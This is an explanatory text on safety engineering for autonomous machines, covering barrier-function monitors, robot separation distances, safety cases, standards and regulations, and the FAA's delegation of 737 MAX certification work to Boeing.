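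Monitors can also catch problems that engineers missed earlier. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for grabbing space debris, with 20 requirements covering matters such as collisions and force. Engineers checked requirements by proof and with monitors, and the monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical arm also showed that hardware limits affected some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

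### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a formula that tells a monitor when to step in. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive number. This lets *h* fall quickly when it is large and less quickly as it shrinks. At *h* = 0 it may not fall at all.

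Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and has to stay at least 0.2 metres away. If its distance from the wall is *d*, then *h* = *d* − 0.2. Driving towards the wall at speed *v* makes *h* fall at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes

*v* ≤ γ(*d* − 0.2)

With γ at 1 per second, the robot may drive at most 1 metre per second when it is 1.2 metres from the wall and 0.5 metres per second at 0.7 metres, and it must stop at 0.2 metres. The monitor changes nothing when the robot is driving below these speeds.

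A larger γ lets the robot go faster for longer but requires harder braking. To follow the speed limit exactly, the robot has to decelerate at γ*v*. With γ at 5, it could still be approaching at 5 metres per second when 1.2 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 25 metres per second squared, which few robots could do. The designer therefore has to include the braking distance in *h*, or the formula will require braking that the motors cannot deliver.

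This is harder if the wall is replaced by a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, because *h* falls even when the robot stands still. With γ at 1 and the person 1.2 metres away, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If something is behind it, there may be no safe command.

### How far should a robot stay from a worker?

Many factories use a rule called *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot may move only while the worker is far enough away for it to stop before they reach it. The required distance is

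*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *D*ₛ + *M*

The first term is how far the person walks at speed *v*ₕ while the robot reacts (*T*ᵣ) and stops (*T*ₛ). The second is how far the robot travels at speed *v*ᵣ before it starts to brake. *D*ₛ is its stopping distance and *M* is a margin for errors. The table uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a robot speed of 1 metre per second and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds.

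| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

If the designer enters a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the true value is 0.3, the monitor lets the worker come more than half a metre too close. The guarantee then fails even though the formula and the software are both correct.

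The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the same terms and splits the margin into three parts: how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them, the error in the person's measured position, and the error in the robot's. The current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, now includes the specification's requirements, and its binding Annex L covers the separation distance (ISO, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, confirm that the specification's separation formulas moved there.

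A designer still has to choose the values. In the virtual-model study, the researchers assumed that a person moves at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace was small. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), another standard, ISO 13855, uses speeds of 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand. With the reaction and stopping times from the virtual-model study, using the 2.0 figure would add about 0.28 metres to the required distance.

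Correct values can also become wrong when heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor changes how a robot reacts and stops. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs 1.90 metres of separation from a worker when it is in good condition. Weaker braking adds 0.70 metres, 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time adds 0.16 metres, and greater sensor uncertainty adds 0.10 metres. The robot now needs 2.86 metres, so a worker 2 metres away is no longer protected.

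The 2025 standard addresses part of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues report new requirements to verify safety settings, protect them against unauthorised changes and use checksums, which detect changes to stored values. But a checksum cannot detect worn brakes, because the stored value stays the same, so someone has to measure the stopping time again.

Slowing the robot reduces the required distance. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking strength and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot in the table would need about 0.51 metres instead of 1.09. The standard also allows *power and force limiting*, which doesn't depend on knowing where the person is and so avoids tracking errors. Contact may happen, but the robot's design keeps the forces low, for example with rounded edges and soft surfaces. Integrators have to measure the forces and pressures of contact. This built-in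 limit doesn't suit a robot that carries a blade.

### What a monitor costs in practice

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on an industrial arm that repeatedly picked up and put down objects. The standard monitor assumed the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, and it could only slow the arm along its planned path. With the study's other settings, the separation formula lets such an arm move at 1 metre per second only when the person is at least 1.48 metres away.

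The other two monitors used a barrier function based on the person's measured speed and acceleration. It predicted how close the person and the arm would get if the arm braked immediately, and required that distance to be at least 0.25 metres. One monitor let the arm leave the planned path freely to avoid the person, while the other required it to stay near the path. In simulation, each monitor ran for 15,000 seconds with the same recorded human movements.

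| | Standard monitor | Barrier, free to leave the path | Barrier, kept near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Average time per lap | 366 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Planned points reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |

The standard monitor made the arm almost useless in this setting. People may then switch the protection off, as they may with needless automatic braking. The version that left the path freely was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its planned points, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace.

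These figures measure productivity. The researchers did not report how often each monitor let the arm come too close, so the comparison does not show which was safest. The barrier versions gain speed partly by replacing a worst-case assumption with a measurement, so they depend more on the camera being accurate.

In tests with a live person, the barrier value sometimes fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the robot. The arm was usually moving away by then, but sometimes it was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse fast enough. The recordings show that safety is guaranteed only while people move within the limits that the robot can match, although Parma and colleagues conclude that their method mathematically guarantees it. They suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for errors in the estimates, which would make the robot slower again.

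### Hazards that monitors create

A monitor that intervenes is another controller acting on the same process, so it can surprise the operator like any other automation. A worker who has learned an arm's usual path may step to one side just as the arm swings that way to avoid them. Parma and colleagues' simulation could not show this, because the people in it were recordings and did not react to the robot. Keeping the arm near its usual path makes it more predictable, which is probably worth completing 205 fewer laps.

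Most monitors fall back on stopping the machine, which is safe only if the machine can stay where it is without causing harm. An arm that freezes while pressing a worker's hand against a bench keeps the hand trapped. A walking humanoid that cuts power to its motors will fall, possibly onto someone. The time a humanoid needs for a controlled stop depends on its balance and its position in the step, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* bases the separation distance on the worst stopping time measured and does not claim a certified distance. In one of the workshop's case studies, engineers chose a different fallback for drones that inspect mines, where signals can drop out and satellite navigation is unavailable. The drone retraces its path and then lands. This is better than landing at once on an unknown surface, but it requires a working record of the path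 and enough battery for the return, so the fallback needs as much checking as the monitor.

A monitor can also override an operator who has information the monitor lacks. Suppose a worker steers a mobile robot quickly towards a wall to get it out from under a falling load. A barrier function that accounts only for the wall will slow the robot down. Similarly, the MD-81's automatic thrust restoration overrode a captain who had reduced power for a good reason.

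An override button would let the operator act in such cases, but it would also let them drive into the wall by mistake. Whether an override makes the machine safer depends on whether the operator's judgment is more reliable than the limit, and that can differ between limits on the same machine. An operator can seldom judge the gap to a worker behind the robot better than a working scanner can measure it, so there is little reason to allow an override there. There is more reason to allow one for a limit on an arm's reach if the operator can see that somebody needs freeing from the arm.

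## What must be shown before release, and who checks it?

Before release, a machine's maker may have hazard analyses, simulations, trials and proofs, each of which covers only some of the dangers. A *safety case* connects them by stating a claim about the machine's safety in a particular use, the evidence for the claim, and the reasoning linking the two. The National Academies give UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example. Those who follow the standard must justify every safety claim this way, including claims about design decisions and test procedures.

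### A small safety case

The factory robot from the previous section has to stop before a walking worker reaches it. Its maker might set the protective distance at 1.4 metres and claim that the arm, moving at 1 metre per second, will always stop in time. That claim depends on four smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone within 1.4 metres | Tests with people of different sizes and in different clothes |
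| The robot starts to brake within 0.2 seconds | 300 timed stops, all within 0.2 seconds |
| The arm then stops within 0.3 seconds | Measurements at full speed with the heaviest load |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | The walking speed in ISO 13855 |

With these values and a margin of 0.2 metres for errors, the separation formula gives a required distance of 1.35 metres. The reasoning is therefore sound, and a reviewer can turn to the evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of stops could still be slower after 300 good ones, so the tests don't support the word "always". The maker could fix this with a separate timer that cuts power to the motors if braking hasn't begun within 0.2 seconds.

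The last line of the table is weaker. The spare 5 centimetres cover a worker who walks at 1.7 metres per second, but one who hurries at 2 metres per second needs 1.55 metres. More tests of the robot would never reveal this, because the mistake is in an assumption about the person. A safety case at least lists that assumption separately, so someone can ask for the evidence. For MCAS, it would have listed the assumption that pilots respond within a few seconds, with almost no evidence to support it.

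The main weakness of safety cases is that the maker usually writes them and has good reason to look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard in the aircraft's design, largely because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

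### Laws and voluntary standards

Some of the rules that makers follow are laws, and others are voluntary standards that experts agree on. The table lists the main ones.

| Rule | Covers | Status | Hazards caused by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in car electronics | Voluntary | Assumes that the intended function is safe |
| ISO 21448 | Cars without faults | Voluntary | Requires a search for situations the car handles dangerously |
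| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | Adds requirements for training data and wrong outputs |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Voluntary | Sets rules for separation distance, contact force and safety settings |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Law in countries that apply it | Requires the car to pass set driving scenarios |
| FAA airworthiness rules | Airliners | US law | Require a safety assessment of the aircraft's systems |
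| Rules on planned changes to medical devices | Updates to approved devices | US law, with non-binding guidance | Require tests that the maker agrees in advance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | Law, from 20 January 2027 | Requires outside assessment of some learned safety functions |

Following a recognised standard is voluntary under EU product law, but if a maker does so, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The maker may prove safety in another way, but that is usually more work.

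ISO 26262 mainly covers faults, but it depends on a judgment about drivers. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how many drivers could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D. For a life-threatening hazard in a common situation, the level is D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could. An engineer who is too optimistic about drivers can therefore lower the requirement by two levels, much as Boeing's optimism about pilots lowered the severity rating of MCAS.

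Under ISO 21448, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by changing the design and search for unknown ones with tests and road data. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hyundai's early braking falls under this standard because every part worked. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, and covers those components from the choice of data to monitoring after release.

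UN Regulation 157 instead requires a car with automated lane keeping to pass a standard set of scenarios before an authority approves it, which the National Academies compare to a driving test. Such a test is easy to check and hard to dispute. But real road conditions vary so much that test tracks can cover only a small part of them, so the National Academies also want simulations, with track tests to confirm that the simulations are realistic.

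### What changed for aircraft and medical devices

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which bars the FAA from delegating its findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed the maker's assumptions about human behaviour. In 2024, the FAA also revised its rules for system safety assessments, which now state explicitly that a single failure must not cause a catastrophic condition.

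MCAS would still have passed under the 2024 wording alone, because Boeing had not rated the hazard as catastrophic. The 2020 law is more relevant, since the assumption about pilots had led to that rating. New requirements can also take decades to apply to an old design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the 737 MAX had to meet a mixture of rules, some dating from the original 737's approval in 1967.

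Medical devices are difficult to check before release because makers keep changing the software. Since 2022, US law has let a maker submit a plan for future changes with its application for a device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, the tests for each one and their likely effect on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

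This suits learned components, which makers often retrain, but it makes the plan's tests very important. A plan that required only higher accuracy would allow an update that breaks a working partnership between operator and machine. A better plan would also limit new errors on cases that the old model got right.

### Machines that learn under EU law

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date officially corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. The law firm Baker McKenzie says makers may assess most machines themselves but must involve an outside body for six high-risk categories. These include safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety ...". Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) adds that makers of self-evolving machines must log safety-relevant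 decisions and keep human intervention possible.

It is hard to decide what counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation contains no explicit technical definition, and argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. It could cover only machines that keep learning during use, or also networks that learned before release and have not changed since. The choice matters a lot because most machine-side failures in trained policies, such as bad habits a robot learned from self-play, are already present at release.

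Several industry associations asked for a delay in the outside assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the European Commission completes its guidance on the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed this in its position paper.

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI, which would have applied to machines on top of the Machinery Regulation. To avoid overlaps, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from that part of the AI Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The amendment changed three articles of the Machinery Regulation but did not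 change the list of high-risk machinery.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), trade unionists Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that makers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

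The move itself did not lengthen the wait, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for other products to the same day in 2028. But the critics are right that protection will be uneven until then. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, a braking network that no longer learns would fall outside that category, and the forklift's maker could sell it without the outside assessment the category requires. The machine would still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

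The amendment also redefined a "safety component" in the AI Act as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. The second criterion is valuable because makers cannot avoid it by describing a dangerous function as a convenience. But it is less clear whether the definition covers a function that does exactly what its maker intended and still endangers the operator. A robot program that saves time by making a worker lean into the arm's path has not failed in the ordinary sense. Authorities could treat its behaviour as a malfunction, but a maker could dispute that.

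### Where standards do not fit learned components

A learned component is specified only by data, so engineers cannot check it against a written specification in the traditional way. The National Academies concluded in a 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems that current learned components do not meet the standards for such systems.

A leading image classifier was right 97% of the time on a common test, while a typical target for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts images and comes from a 2019 paper, engineers often set the second per hour of operation, and most wrong labels are harmless. But the gap is much too large for better training alone to close.

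Engineers normally close such gaps with redundancy. If six camera-based detectors each miss 3% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, all six miss the same person with probability 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion. But if dense fog blinds all six in one case out of 10,000, the system will miss at least one pedestrian in 10,000, no matter how many more cameras the engineers add. A different type of sensor, such as radar, helps more than another camera because it fails in different conditions.

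Another remedy is for the component to report how uncertain it is. When it reports 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can then slow down and look again. This only works if the component also recognises unfamiliar situations. The National Academies point out that developers test this ability with unfamiliar examples they have collected themselves. Developers therefore have to assume that future surprises will resemble those examples, and they cannot check that assumption before release.

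The study describes what was known at the end of 2024, and some of the techniques have improved since. But we still couldn't check that assumption even with a much better network, which is a strong reason to keep monitoring a machine after release.

The study contains findings and research priorities rather than a numbered list of recommendations, but the committee does say what it wants to change. Makers should show that a system is sufficiently safe before wide use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. The National Academies also propose:

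- review boards for planned deployments, like those that review experiments on people;
- test scenarios that experts regularly change, so that makers can't design a machine just to pass;
- reports of crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would publish its analyses;
- compulsory upgrades to remove known causes of accidents from machines already in use.

Testing before release is not enough, because ruling out rare failures takes so many runs that strictly requiring it could keep a useful machine off the market for years. The reporting proposal is therefore probably as important as the proof required before release. Uber's operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks before the Tempe crash, and a duty to report and analyse such encounters might have exposed the gap in the software.

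### Who checks the maker?

According to the National Academies, the FAA generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft system, while NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, more often gets involved near the end. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if a hazard later appears on the road.

Early involvement did not protect the passengers of the 737 MAX, because the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, some Boeing employees made findings on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that the FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans, and more as the project went on. The FAA initially retained the safety documents related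 to MCAS but later delegated those too.

The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to judge what it was delegating. Some of its staff may have attended briefings, but the documents Boeing submitted would not have shown them which sensor MCAS relied on or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the assessment were in Boeing's internal papers. MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements was not fully aware of it.

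Part of the problem was deciding what counted as new. Other countries' authorities have published criteria for what a maker must show them, such as how critical or novel a feature is. The panel thought MCAS was clearly novel, but Boeing's engineers disagreed, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. If the maker decides what is new enough to mention, the regulator may never hear about the features that most need checking.

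### For and against delegation

The best argument for delegation is the manufacturer's expertise. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, 24 of them engineers. To repeat all of Boeing's checks, the FAA would have had to hire hundreds of specialists, many of them probably from Boeing. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work, and flying has become extremely safe under this system. When the panel reported in 2019, the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The panel did not call for an end to delegation, and it held that even extensive delegation need not reduce safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

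The safety record is good evidence that delegation works for familiar technology, but weaker evidence that it works for new software, because a few badly assessed functions would barely change an average over millions of flights.

One argument against delegation is that company employees who act for the regulator may face undue pressure. The panel found signs of this among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and the FAA's own interviews had led to a formal finding about it. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to resolve any question or problem internally first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. An employee with doubts about MCAS would therefore have had no easy way to raise them privately with the FAA.

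A regulator that delegates difficult questions may also gradually lose the ability to judge the answers. The FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with limited experience. The panel suggested that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved in the work.

The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. That is plausible, since an engineer who saw the single vane and the larger limit together would have had an obvious reason to question the design. But Boeing's assumption that pilots would promptly trim away heavy control forces came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer who trusted that guidance might have accepted the same rating.

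A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they can make different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If both rely on the same wrong figure for reaction time, both will miss every hazard that depends on it, even if they work for different organizations. For learned components, the National Academies recommend that a separate team decide what test data it needs and collect the data itself. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, because disagreements would expose doubtful assumptions.

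Independence from the maker still matters, because reviewers must also be free to report what they find. The 2020 law made it illegal for managers at an aircraft maker to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. The outside assessor that the EU requires for some machines is further removed from the designers than the internal safety group that the panel recommended. But the maker chooses and pays the assessor, and may know far more about the product than the assessor does.

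The maker's specialists can reasonably check routine calculations, but someone outside the project should check new functions and assumptions about the operator. The outsider also has to look for hazards that the rules do not cover. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote to the FAA that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".
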